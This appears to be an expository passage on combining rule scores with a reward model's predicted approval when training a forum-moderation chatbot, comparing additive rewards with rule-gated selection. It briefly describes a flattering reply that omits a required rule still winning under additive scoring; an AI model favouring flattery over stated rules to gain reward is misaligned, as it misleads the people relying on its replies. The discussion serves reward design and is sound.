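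If a developer computes the reward by adding rule scores to predicted approval, enough approval can outweigh a broken rule. In the earlier example, naming the rule is worth 1.8 points, so a flattering reply that leaves it out still wins if the reward model scores it more than 1.8 points higher. Han and colleagues suggest a stricter approach for their chatbot, which counts "love" reactions only if a reply is also helpful enough. A forum could similarly discard drafts that break a rule and use members' preferences to choose among the rest. Approval could then no longer make up for a false threat, but a mistake by the grader could block a good reply.

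Neither arrangement anticipates every case. A ban on slurs, for example, may make no exception for reclaimed ones. The forum can find such gaps by continuing to collect members' preferences after the rules are in place. When members repeatedly prefer a draft that the rules reject, moderators can examine those cases, as OpenAI's experts examined mismatched labels, and decide whether to change the rule or overrule the members.
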